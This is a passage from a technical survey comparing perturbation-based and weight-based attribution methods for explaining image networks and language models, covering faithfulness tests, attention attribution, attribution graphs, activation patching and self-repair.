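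The methods that Gu and colleagues compared in 2026 show the same advantage in insertion tests. The searches among them pick the regions that give the highest score when the rest of the picture is hidden, which is almost exactly what an insertion test measures. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that answers questions about pictures, a greedy search started from the team's TRACE mask scored 0.935 for insertion on POPE, a set of questions about which objects a picture contains. LLaVA-CAM, which doesn't search over masked pictures, scored 0.765. Much of that gap could come from using the same criterion to make and test the map. IGOS++, which also optimises a mask, scored only 0.775, so perturbing the picture doesn't guarantee a high score.

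Other results contradict the broad form of the objection. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) includes a pixel-flipping comparison on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, using 565 test photographs from 50 classes. The table shows the area under the curve for the first 5% and 20% of flips, where lower is better.

| Method | First 5% | First 20% |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP (relevance propagation for transformers) | 7.77 | 6.43 |
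| SmoothGrad | 8.10 | 7.02 |
| Kernel SHAP | 8.29 | 7.50 |
| Gradient | 8.45 | 8.08 |

AttnLRP beat Kernel SHAP, although only Kernel SHAP makes its map by removing parts of the picture. But Kernel SHAP used 2,208 runs per picture and 80 superpixels, so it couldn't rank the pixels within a superpixel. The researchers also chose each method's settings by how well its maps marked the object in 50 other pictures, not by their pixel-flipping results. Some of the researchers work at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, where Samek, one of the developers of relevance propagation, also worked.

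Deletion tests can favour weight-based maps even more clearly. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) tested many methods on two convolutional networks, with 3,000 photographs each. On VGG16, integrated gradients did better than RISE, the random-mask method, on deletion (0.039 against 0.103, where lower is better) but worse on insertion (0.098 against 0.431, where higher is better).

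Both results may arise because maps from integrated gradients are often speckled. Deleting the top-ranked pixels then leaves a picture full of tiny holes, and inserting them gives a black picture with isolated dots. If the network can't recognise either picture, the score is low in both tests, whether or not the map marked the right pixels. RISE marks smooth regions, which leave larger pieces of the object intact.

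The tests therefore favour maps that match the particular perturbation, as in Huber and colleagues' Atari study, and either family can provide them.

Despite this objection, an intervention is still the most direct evidence of what a network depends on. An output depends on x1 if some change in x1 would change the output, and the way to check this is to change x1. Patterns in the data are no substitute, because an input can vary with the output without affecting it. In the earlier example with three channels, x3 rose and fell with the model's output although the model did not use it.

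An unfaithful map can also pass a test more easily if the test doesn't measure how changing the input affects the network's output. Yeh and colleagues define "sensitivity" as the largest change in a map when the input moves slightly, and point out that a map with the same scores for every input would be perfectly stable. The parameter-randomisation test can reveal that a map ignores the weights, but passing it doesn't show that the scores are right.

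Yeh and colleagues also tested whether low infidelity helps people. They made pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one network that relied on the animal and another that relied on the caption. Sixteen people saw maps and had to say which half the network used. They were right 88% of the time with the map fitted to removing either half, but only 47% to 53% of the time with integrated gradients, the gradient and SmoothGrad, which is about as often as by guessing. The comparison is unfair as a test of general explanations because the first map's perturbation matched the question exactly, but that match makes the map useful to someone who has that question.

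A fair comparison should report results for several kinds of perturbation, none of them used to make any of the maps being compared. Anyone who calls a map "faithful" should specify which changes it predicts the effects of.

### Three repairs and what they cost

These tests also share a flaw with perturbation-based maps. The score can fall because an altered picture is strange rather than because it has lost information.

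Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in 2019. They removed the highest-ranked pixels from the pictures, trained a new network on the altered pictures so that these would be familiar to it, and measured its accuracy. If accuracy falls a lot, the removed pixels contained information that the remaining ones couldn't replace. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), several methods did little better than random rankings.

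Retraining takes a lot of computation because each combination of method and fraction of removed pixels needs its own network. Comparing five methods at five fractions takes 25 training runs, before any repetitions.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the data and the original network uses only x1. A faithful map ranks x1 first. But after x1 is removed, a new network can use x2 and predict just as well, so the map gets no credit under ROAR. ROAR therefore measures an input's unique information, but the original network may rely on inputs that have none. The new network can also learn from the shape of the removed area, which has the outline of a bird if exactly the bird's pixels are removed.

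ROAD, which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoids retraining by making the removed pixels harder to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. In a row of pixels with the values 10, 80 and 30, removing the middle pixel changes its value to about 20. ROAD needs much less computation than ROAR and tests the original network.

The drawback is that a pixel that is easy to guess from its neighbours hardly changes, as with Zintgraf and colleagues' replacement patches. A large hole also becomes a smooth, slightly noisy area, which may still be unlike a real photograph.

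Another approach is to accept the artefacts and estimate their size. In *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, Brocki and Chung (2022) blur the pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first. If blurring the least important fifth of each picture barely lowers the accuracy, the blurring itself probably does little harm.

Let F be the area above the accuracy curve when the most important pixels go first, and U the area when the least important go first. Each has a part due to lost information and a part due to artefacts:

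F = F_info + F_art and U = U_info + U_art

Only the totals are measurable. Brocki and Chung therefore repeat the test with masks that belong to other, randomly chosen pictures, which gives the totals F′ and U′. These masks should contain no information about the picture they cover, so both orders should remove equally relevant pixels. The difference F′ − U′ then comes only from artefacts. If swapping the masks leaves the average artefacts unchanged, it equals F_art − U_art. Since U_art can't exceed U, it follows that

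F_art ≤ U + F′ − U′

Subtracting this bound from F gives the smallest loss of accuracy that missing information could have caused.

They tested four gradient-based methods on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs, blurring 20% of the pixels. The table gives areas multiplied by 100.

| Ranking | F | Bound on artefacts | Range for lost information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 6.0 | 0.2 | 5.8 to 6.0 |
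| Squared SmoothGrad | 5.7 | 0.2 | 5.5 to 5.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.8 | 0.3 | 4.5 to 4.8 |
| Gradient | 3.8 | 0.4 | 3.4 to 3.8 |
| Random | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 to 2.1 |

The ranges don't overlap, so artefacts can't explain the order if the assumptions hold. The assumption that a mask from another picture is irrelevant is doubtful, because objects are usually near the centre of a photograph. This error is harmless, because it makes F′ − U′ too large, which only widens the ranges. The assumption about average artefacts is riskier, because blurring part of an object may create stranger shapes than blurring part of the background.

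The method needs four curves instead of one. It also needs a well-chosen blur, since a slight blur removes almost no information and a strong one turns the area into a flat patch of colour. Brocki and Chung chose a radius at which blurring the whole picture reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

### Hiding patches of a breast scan

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the choice of replacement affects the result in a medical task. Their network, a vision transformer, classified MRI scans of single breasts as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. It was right for 57% of the 116 test scans. The seven methods they tested all use the network's gradients, its attention (the numbers that determine how much each patch draws on the others), or both, so the study compares no perturbation-based maps.

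They hid patches in four ways. Two replaced the patches with black or white, which have values far outside the range of the scans. A third used the darkest value in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, stopped the network from using the hidden patches. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better, for four of the methods and a random ranking.

| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
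|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |

With black patches, no method clearly beats the random ranking, apparently because the patches disturb the network so much that their position hardly matters. With attention masking, the best methods beat the random ranking by a wide margin.

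In Poolpol and colleagues' results, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout lead in every column, and their order changes only by differences well within the margins of error. The replacement mostly affects whether the test can distinguish a good map from a random one. Their conclusion that the rankings depend strongly on the replacement is therefore broader than these results support. They also say that methods perform like random masking under fixed-intensity replacement, but that is true only of black patches.

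The choice of class also had a large effect. A Grad-CAM map explains one class, whereas a plain attention map is the same for every class. To compare them on equal terms, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient-based maps over the three classes. Under attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random, while a plain attention map from the last layer scored 0.407. Grad-CAM's lead over attention therefore depended on knowing which class to explain. The averaged maps also used absolute gradients, so the loss of signs may account for part of the worse score.

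Poolpol and colleagues note that patch size and the choice between measuring the score of the predicted or the true class can also affect such tests, but they didn't vary either. The choice of class could matter a great deal, since the predicted and true classes differ for 43% of the test scans. The portion of the deletion curve used also made a small difference. The two leading methods tied over the whole curve, but Gradient Attention Rollout was slightly ahead over the first 30%, at 0.110 versus 0.117.

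### The same output by another route

Even a well-designed deletion or insertion test measures only the output. In the small network, the original input (1, 1, 0.5) and the altered input (1, 1, −0.5) both give 1.5, but the contribution of x3 passes through h2 in the first case and h3 in the second. Switching off h2 reveals the difference, because the output falls to 1 for the original input and stays at 1.5 for the altered one.

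Zhang and McMillan call this "pathway rerouting", and they built a method that provokes it. Their optimiser, EQO, searches for the masks that give the highest insertion curve:

1. Choose five levels, at which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the picture is hidden.
2. At each level, use gradient descent to find the mask that raises the logit most, with each smaller visible area inside the next larger one.
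3. Average the five masks to get a score for each pixel.

This is an extreme case of the circularity objection, because the map is optimised for the test that scores it. The maps had an insertion score of 0.849 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method. But they were fragmented, and their deletion score of 0.207 was the worst of all. The same optimisation also made convolutional networks predict the requested class in 93% to 100% of cases when it started from a completely black picture, so masking can create the evidence that the network responds to.

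To find out whether the masked pictures used the original route, the researchers looked at channels, groups of hidden units that apply the same filter across the picture. For each intact picture, they switched off channels near the end of the network one by one, always choosing the one that lowered the class probability most, until the probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off and calculated

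ρ = insertion score with the channels off / normal insertion score

A high ρ means that the masked pictures reach the output without the channels that supported the original prediction.

| Method | Insertion, ResNet-50 | ρ, ResNet-50 | ρ, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQO | 0.849 | 0.822 | 0.793 |
| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.590 | 0.422 | 0.360 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.433 | 0.388 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.382 | 0.357 |

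EQO kept about four fifths of its insertion score, whereas the other methods lost more than half. Switching off the same number of random channels left the scores almost unchanged, so the channels originally switched off did matter. Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any step in the search for masks that would move a hidden unit further from its value for the intact picture. In the version shown, ClipGrad lost most of EQO's gain, and the black-picture trick then worked in only about 0.1% of cases.

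RISE has the lowest ρ in the table although it makes its maps entirely from perturbed pictures, so rerouting isn't a general fault of perturbation-based maps. It happens when an optimiser has enough freedom to exploit the test. Gu and colleagues' searches also optimise a score on masked pictures, but they choose among a limited number of whole regions, which leaves much less room to exploit it. Measuring ρ for their maps would show whether any rerouting remains.

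The researchers also compared the hidden units' values for masked and intact pictures. They report that EQO's masked pictures produced values less similar in direction to the original ones than the other methods' did, but in their table integrated gradients scored even lower on VGG16, at 0.260 to EQO's 0.344. This comparison is harder to interpret, because masked pictures that the network can't recognise will also produce unusual hidden values, even if the network doesn't reach its original answer by a new route.

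The ρ test also has limits. Switching off channels can put the network in an unnatural state, just as blacking out patches can, and no value of ρ marks the point where a map becomes unfaithful. On DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, the researchers hid patches instead of switching off channels, and the test failed to single out EQO, whose ratio of 0.453 was slightly below AttnLRP's 0.467. Zhang and McMillan demonstrated the exploit only with black, blurred and single-colour replacements, and note that more realistic ones, including ROAD's, might limit it.

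## How do the two approaches compare in language models?

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a logit to every possible next token. A sensitivity map scores how much each token of the prompt mattered to the token the model produced. Both approaches carry over from image networks, with two complications. Prompts can be thousands of tokens long, and language models contain attention layers, which multiply values calculated from the input by one another.

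### Attention weights as importance scores

An attention layer lets each position in the text collect information from other positions. It has several parts called heads, and each head calculates three vectors for every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. For the token at position t, the head then calculates

z_j = q_t · k_j / √d

A_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_i exp(z_i)

output = Σ_j A_j · v_j

where d is the length of the key vectors. The attention weight A_j sets how much of token j's value goes into the output. Unlike the trained weights of a network, attention weights change with every input.

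Attention weights are convenient to use as importance scores because they are positive, add up to one and require no extra computation. In 2019, Jain and Wallace tested whether they reflect importance in recurrent networks with an attention layer. They compared the attention weights with gradients and with the change in output when each word was removed. The correlations were usually weak. They also found that very different attention weights could often produce nearly the same prediction. Serrano and Smith set attention weights to zero, starting with the largest, until the network changed its decision. When they used gradients to rank the weights, the decision often changed after fewer weights had been set to zero.

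Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative attention weights separately for each text, with the rest of the network fixed, so a trained network might never produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. When they used each set of weights to guide a simpler model, the original weights worked better than the alternatives, which suggests the original weights contained real information about the words. Researchers now tend to take a middle position. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) cites both 2019 tests for the view that raw attention is "not always faithful".

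Attention weights can mislead partly because a head's output also depends on the words' values. Suppose a head gives two words attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their values are the single numbers 1 and 6. The output is 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 6 = 2, and the second word supplies 1.2 of it despite having a quarter of the first word's attention. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues found that many heads in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, gave large attention weights to separators, commas and full stops. The value vectors of these tokens were close to zero, so they added almost nothing to the output.

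Having many layers adds another difficulty, because by the later layers each position already contains information from other words. Attention rollout deals with this by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. But it leaves out the values and the layers between the attention layers, as You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*.

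### Relevance through an attention layer

Relevance propagation includes the values, but its basic rule assumes that fixed weights multiply the inputs. In attention, both factors depend on the input. CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP, from Achtibat and colleagues in 2024, also sends relevance through the attention weights:

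1. It divides the output's relevance among the products A_j · v_j in proportion to their size, then gives half of each share to the value and half to the attention weight.
2. It carries the relevance of the attention weights back through the softmax with the rule R(z_j) = z_j · (R(A_j) − A_j · Σ_i R(A_i)).
3. It gives half of each R(z_j) to the query and half to the key.

In the example with two words, suppose the raw scores z are 1.39 and 0, which produce the attention weights 0.8 and 0.2. The output's relevance is 2. The values receive relevances of 0.4 and 0.6, and so do the attention weights. The softmax rule turns the attention weights' relevances into 1.39 · (0.4 − 0.8) = −0.55 and 0 · (0.6 − 0.2) = 0. Half of the −0.55 goes to the first word's key, which brings that word's total to 0.4 − 0.28 = 0.12. The other half goes to the query of the token at position t.

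| Score | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| CP-LRP | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| AttnLRP | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| Fall in output when the word is masked | −4 | 1 |

Masking the first word raises the output from 2 to 6, because the attention weights must still add up to one and the second word now gets all the weight. CP-LRP can't detect this competition between words. AttnLRP partly accounts for it by lowering the first word's score.

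The softmax rule also has a weakness. It multiplies by z_j, so, like gradient times input, it depends on where zero falls on the input's scale. If different keys raised both raw scores by 3, the attention weights and the output would stay the same, but AttnLRP's scores would become −0.48 and 1.2.

You et al. show that AttnLRP also depends on the order of multiplication. With inputs of 2, 3 and 4, the product x1 · x2 · x3 is 24. If a network calculates (x1 · x2) · x3, halving the score at each multiplication gives the inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it calculates x1 · (x2 · x3), the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Removing any one input lowers the output by 24 in both networks.

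### Propagated scores and word removal

The same researchers tested how closely such scores match the effect of removing words in BERT, which they had trained further to classify film reviews from SST (single sentences) and IMDB (longer reviews) as positive or negative. They masked one token at a time, measured the change in the logit, and correlated these changes with each map's scores. In a separate removal test, they masked tokens cumulatively, once starting from the least important and once from the most important, and subtracted the second result from the first.

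| Map | Correlation with word removal, SST | Removal test, SST | Correlation with word removal, IMDB | Removal test, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word removal | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

In the shallow review classifier that Ancona and colleagues tested, all the methods agreed almost perfectly with removal, but none does in BERT. The removal test by You and colleagues suggests that the low correlations in BERT are not errors in the propagated maps. Both maps did better on the test than single-word removal, by a factor of two on the longer reviews, although You and colleagues treat single-word removal as the reference and count the low correlations as errors. A long review often repeats its verdict, so removing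 one favourable word changes little. Occlusion also fell behind on larger sets of inputs in image networks.

The correlations may also be lower than they should be because the researchers divided each map by the sum of its scores before comparing the maps. If that sum is negative, the division reverses every sign and turns a good match into a bad one.

To find which layers made AttnLRP's scores differ from the effects of removing words, You and colleagues replaced its attention rule with CP-LRP's in some layers and not others. The correlation between the scores and those effects rose most when they replaced the rule in the middle and later layers. They attribute the mismatch to AttnLRP's softmax rule, which approximates a curved function with a straight line and so is inaccurate for a change as large as removing a word. They say that CP-LRP does worse than AttnLRP on insertion and deletion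 tests, but their results show this only for the single sentences.

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares propagation with a perturbation method in a larger model, Llama 3.1-8B. The researchers asked the model 350 questions about short passages, averaging 169 tokens. The perturbation method, AtMan, changes the raw attention scores instead of deleting words. The researchers' own method, MACS, takes each word's largest attention weight in each layer and multiplies these weights across the layers.

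| Map | Ranks the answer's words first (higher is better) | Removal test (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| MACS | 0.601 | −0.118 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | −0.126 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | −0.021 |
| Attention rollout | 0.147 | −0.039 |
| Random | 0.113 | 0.003 |

The left column measures how well each map matches the part of the passage that people had marked as the answer, which is what a person would expect the model to use. The right column measures how much worse the model predicts the text after losing the top-ranked tokens than after losing the bottom-ranked ones. AtMan did poorly on this test even though the test perturbs the input, which is further evidence that such tests don't automatically favour perturbation-based maps. MACS uses only attention weights and did almost as well as AttnLRP, so rollout's weakness is how it combines those weights.

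### Sixty failures

Maps can also help explain why a model made a mistake. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) located the first wrong token in each failed answer and chose an alternative that would have led to a correct answer. They then explained the difference between the two tokens' logits. Subtracting one logit from the other also removes any term that all the logits share.

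The researchers masked the highest-scoring tokens in 60 failures in instruction following, coding, mathematics and AI agent tasks until the model no longer preferred the wrong token.

| Map | Tokens masked, on average | Failures changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

AttnLRP and CP-LRP are too close to rank on 60 cases. Their lead over the gradient is clearer, but the gradient baseline probably ignores signs, which would put it at a disadvantage here, as in the brain-scan benchmark.

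A changed answer also isn't necessarily correct, because masking two words can make a prompt unintelligible. The comparison doesn't include random masking or a ranking by word removal, so it doesn't show that propagated scores are better than removal. Masking each token in turn would find every failure that masking a single token can change.

The failures studied were also unusually clear. Between 17% and 41% of those collected on each benchmark met the researchers' conditions. Most of the rest were excluded because no single alternative token led the model back to a correct answer. Even among the clear cases, many mathematical errors remained unexplained.

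### What word removal costs on a long prompt

Prompts in the agent tasks averaged 12,374 tokens. Removing each token in turn from a prompt of that length takes 12,374 runs of the model, while AttnLRP needs one forward and one backward pass. This difference matters more than any of the accuracy figures when someone has hundreds of failures to examine.

The usual way to reduce the cost is to remove whole sentences or passages. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the score for passage i as

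score = log p(answer | whole prompt) − log p(answer | prompt without passage i)

where the answer is the one that the model gave to the whole prompt. A low score doesn't show that the model ignored the passage. If the passage states a fact that the model also learned in training, the model can give the same answer without it. The paper uses this to sort passages, and labels a passage as the source of the answer if it has at least an average share of the positive scores. But some passage always has at least an average share, so the rule names a source whenever any removal lowers the probability at all, however slightly.

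Another approach removes random sets of passages and fits a simple model to the results, as LIME does. According to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), this takes at least 32 runs to match AT2, a method that learns from removals how much each attention head's weights should count. Once trained, AT2 takes less than half the time of a single forward pass.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate the removal scores themselves without removing every token. They give each token a number w_i that fades it out of the attention layers, from 0 (present) to 1 (masked). With g_i for the gradient with respect to w_i and H_ij for the rate at which g_i changes with w_j, the effect of masking token i is

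change in output = g_i + ½ · H_ii + …

A backward pass gives every g_i at once. To estimate every H_ii, the method draws a random number r_i for each token, with mean 0 and variance 1, and calculates how the gradient changes when all the w_i move together in proportion to these numbers. For token i, that change is Σ_j H_ij · r_j. Multiplying it by r_i and averaging over many draws leaves only H_ii, because r_i · r_j averages 0 for two different tokens and 1 for the same token. Each draw is used for all the tokens, so the number of draws doesn't have to grow with the prompt. The method estimates the later terms similarly.

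Liaw and colleagues prove that halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number of evaluations if the later terms shrink quickly enough. Each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary run because it includes higher derivatives. Their experiment used a billion-parameter model and one prompt with 12 passages, one of which contained the answer. They measured the decisive passage's effect by removing it and used the estimates only for the other 11. They call this a proof of concept and say that removing all 12 might have been faster. The method is interesting for comparing the two families because it calculates a perturbation score almost entirely from derivatives.

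### Weights between learned features

Researchers study connections inside the model to learn what it does with the words, which word-level maps don't show. They again choose between reading weights and changing something to see the effect.

Single hidden units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a transcoder, a second network that imitates one of the model's feed-forward layers with thousands of units called features. Only a few features are active at any token, and people can describe many of them, for example as responding to forms of one word. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the model's internal state. The contribution of an earlier feature a to a later feature b is

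activation of a × (decoder of a · encoder of b)

The part in brackets depends only on the weights and corresponds to a connection weight. The whole expression corresponds to weight times input.

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested how far the weights alone can explain a feature. One feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, responds to the word "all". But the tokens with the strongest direct weights to it were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", and none of them activated the feature when the researchers ran the model on them.

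They also traced the feature's activity for the prompt "The team completed all". The largest contribution, 8.91, came from the word "all", and the next, 8.03, from a feature in layer 18. In this case, reading the weights correctly identified the connection between the two features and linked the layer 18 feature to "all", "All" and "ALL", but it failed for the direct path from words to layer 20.

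The researchers' method, WeightLens, therefore checks the evidence from the weights by running the model. It selects unusually strong connections, collects the tokens they point to, runs the model on each token alone and keeps only those that activate the feature. Some descriptions passed this check for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B.

The check can also reject a correct connection. One feature responds to code that draws plots, and its weights link it to an earlier feature for words such as "plotted". The word "plotted" alone doesn't activate the feature, presumably because the feature also needs the surrounding code, so WeightLens discards the connection. The remaining description mentions only "receptor", which activates the feature but isn't what it mainly responds to. Features that depend on context are most common in the middle layers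 of Gemma and Llama, where fewer weight-based descriptions pass the check.

### Attribution graphs

In their 2025 circuit-tracing work at Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe a general reason why weights can mislead. A model stores far more features than its internal vectors have dimensions, so features overlap and unrelated ones get nonzero connections. This interference has no effect if the connected features are never active together, but the weights don't show whether they are. The researchers tried adjusting the weights to favor connections between features that are often active together. Golimblevskaia and colleagues note that the results often differed greatly from the raw weights and depended on the texts used to measure the activity.

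Attribution graphs avoid much of this problem by describing the model's computation on a single prompt. Researchers replace the feed-forward layers with transcoders, run the prompt, and hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from that run. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later one. The resulting graph traces these contributions from the words of the prompt through the features to the output. Inactive features contribute nothing, just as inactive ReLU units contribute nothing to a gradient.

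CP-LRP also simplifies by holding the attention weights fixed, and it has the same drawback. The graph shows what information a head moved from one word to another, but not why the head attended to the first word.

The graph also describes the transcoders, which only approximate the model. Anthropic's researchers therefore checked their graphs by changing features in the original model. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from "Dallas" to features for Texas, and then to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, and the weights and activations alone could not have provided that evidence. However, a successful check of one path doesn't establish that the graph contains all the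 important ones.

Tan and colleagues point out that graphs of this kind take a lot of computation to make and are mostly limited to short prompts. They used AttnLRP to build a coarser version whose nodes are the model's internal states at each token instead of learned features. In one case, a model had to repeat a request word for word and then give its answer. After repeating the request, it wrote "First", the opening word of the next instruction in the prompt, instead of starting its answer. The word-level map did little to explain this error. The graph showed the wrong token and the right one gaining support at similar rates in the lower layers, with the wrong one gaining it faster in the upper layers.

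### Activation patching and its approximation

Activation patching measures internal connections entirely by intervention. It needs two similar prompts with different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of":

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activity of its components.
2. Run it on the first prompt again, but replace one component's activity with the saved activity from the second.
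3. Measure how far the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome".

The replacement values come from a real prompt, so they are usually less artificial than zeros. But each component must be tested in a separate run. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) gives the example of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with about 14,000 units to test, and notes that the computation for attention in each run grows with the square of the prompt's length. Tan and colleagues add that a suitable second prompt is often hard to construct for a real failure.

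Attribution patching replaces these runs with a gradient:

estimated change = gradient × (replacement activity − original activity)

Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all the components. Each estimate is the gradient times the change, with the second prompt as the baseline, so the method has the same weaknesses as the gradient-times-change map.

The small network from the earlier sections shows where the estimate fails. Its output is 1.5 at (1, 1, 0.5) and 0 at (0, 0, 0). The table compares the actual and estimated effects of copying values in either direction.

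| Copied | Into (1, 1, 0.5): actual fall | Estimated fall | Into (0, 0, 0): actual rise | Estimated rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| h1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The estimates for h1 are exact because nothing nonlinear lies between h1 and the output. For x1 and x2 together, the estimate is too low in one direction and too high in the other. The actual effects also depend on the direction. Copying x1 into (1, 1, 0.5) shows that the original x1 isn't necessary for the output, and copying it into (0, 0, 0) shows that x1 alone can raise the output by 1. Reports of patching results should therefore state which run supplied the values.

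### Self-repair

Switching off a component can also change what other components do. Wang and colleagues found this in 2022 when they studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A few attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the output. After the researchers switched these heads off, other heads that had contributed little began to copy the name, and the model still did the task fairly well.

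This is self-repair, and it differs from redundancy among inputs because the backup takes over only when the original component is removed. Suppose component A adds 2 to a logit, and component B adds ReLU(1 − A). While A is on, B is inactive and the logit is 2. Without A, B adds 1, so the logit falls only to 1. Ablation therefore gives A a score of 1, although all of the original logit came from A. The gradient of the logit with respect to A is 1, because B is inactive, and multiplying this by A's value gives a score of 2. Both scores are correct in this case, but the weight-based score measures what A contributed to the original logit, while ablation measures how much the logit would fall without A.

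Later work found self-repair in larger models, including some trained without dropout. Dropout randomly switches off units during training, which might have explained the backups. The repair is usually incomplete and varies from prompt to prompt.

Some of the compensation for a removed component happens without a backup component. Before calculating the logits, a language model rescales its internal vector to a standard length. Suppose two components write vectors of length 3 and 4 at right angles, so the total has length 5. Rescaling the total to length 1 shrinks the second component's part to 4/5 = 0.8. Without the first component, the total has length 4, so the second component's part becomes 1 after rescaling, even though the component's activity hasn't changed.

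Ablating components one at a time can therefore make them look unimportant throughout a model. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that changing one transcoder feature rarely had much effect on the text the model produced. They suggest changing groups of features instead, which brings back the problem of choosing the groups.

### Switching off single weights

A single trained weight is the smallest part of a network that can be ablated. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ablated thousands of weights, one at a time, in four small language models. Two of the models were sparse, with about 98% or 99% of their weights forced to zero by training, and two were ordinary dense models.

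For each weight, they set it to zero, ran the model on a collection of texts and noted where the predictions changed most. Another language model then wrote a short rule for these places, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". To test the rule, the researchers kept the weight at zero everywhere except where the rule applied, and calculated

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

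Suppose the model's prediction loss is 2.000 normally, 2.010 without the weight and 2.001 with the weight restored only where the rule applies. The recovery is 1 − 0.001 / 0.010 = 0.9. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply should recover almost nothing. A weight passed if its rule recovered at least 75% of the loss, the opposite rule recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the tokens.

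| Model | Passed on the texts used to write the rule | Passed on new texts | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, computer code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages count only nonzero weights. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31%, which doesn't match any of these columns. The right-hand column is the most trustworthy, because many weights have such small effects that a rule can pass on one sample by luck. In that column, ablation identifies a simple role for hardly any of the weights in the dense models. Most language models in use are dense, so the result gives little support for explaining them one weight at a time.

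In the sparse model for code, one hidden unit was active on numbers and had nine nonzero input weights. Ablation showed that different weights mattered in different cases, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. The unit's activity alone would have suggested only that it detects digits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that their rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. For example, a rule that a weight matters for two-digit numbers doesn't show whether it makes the model more or less likely to write another digit.
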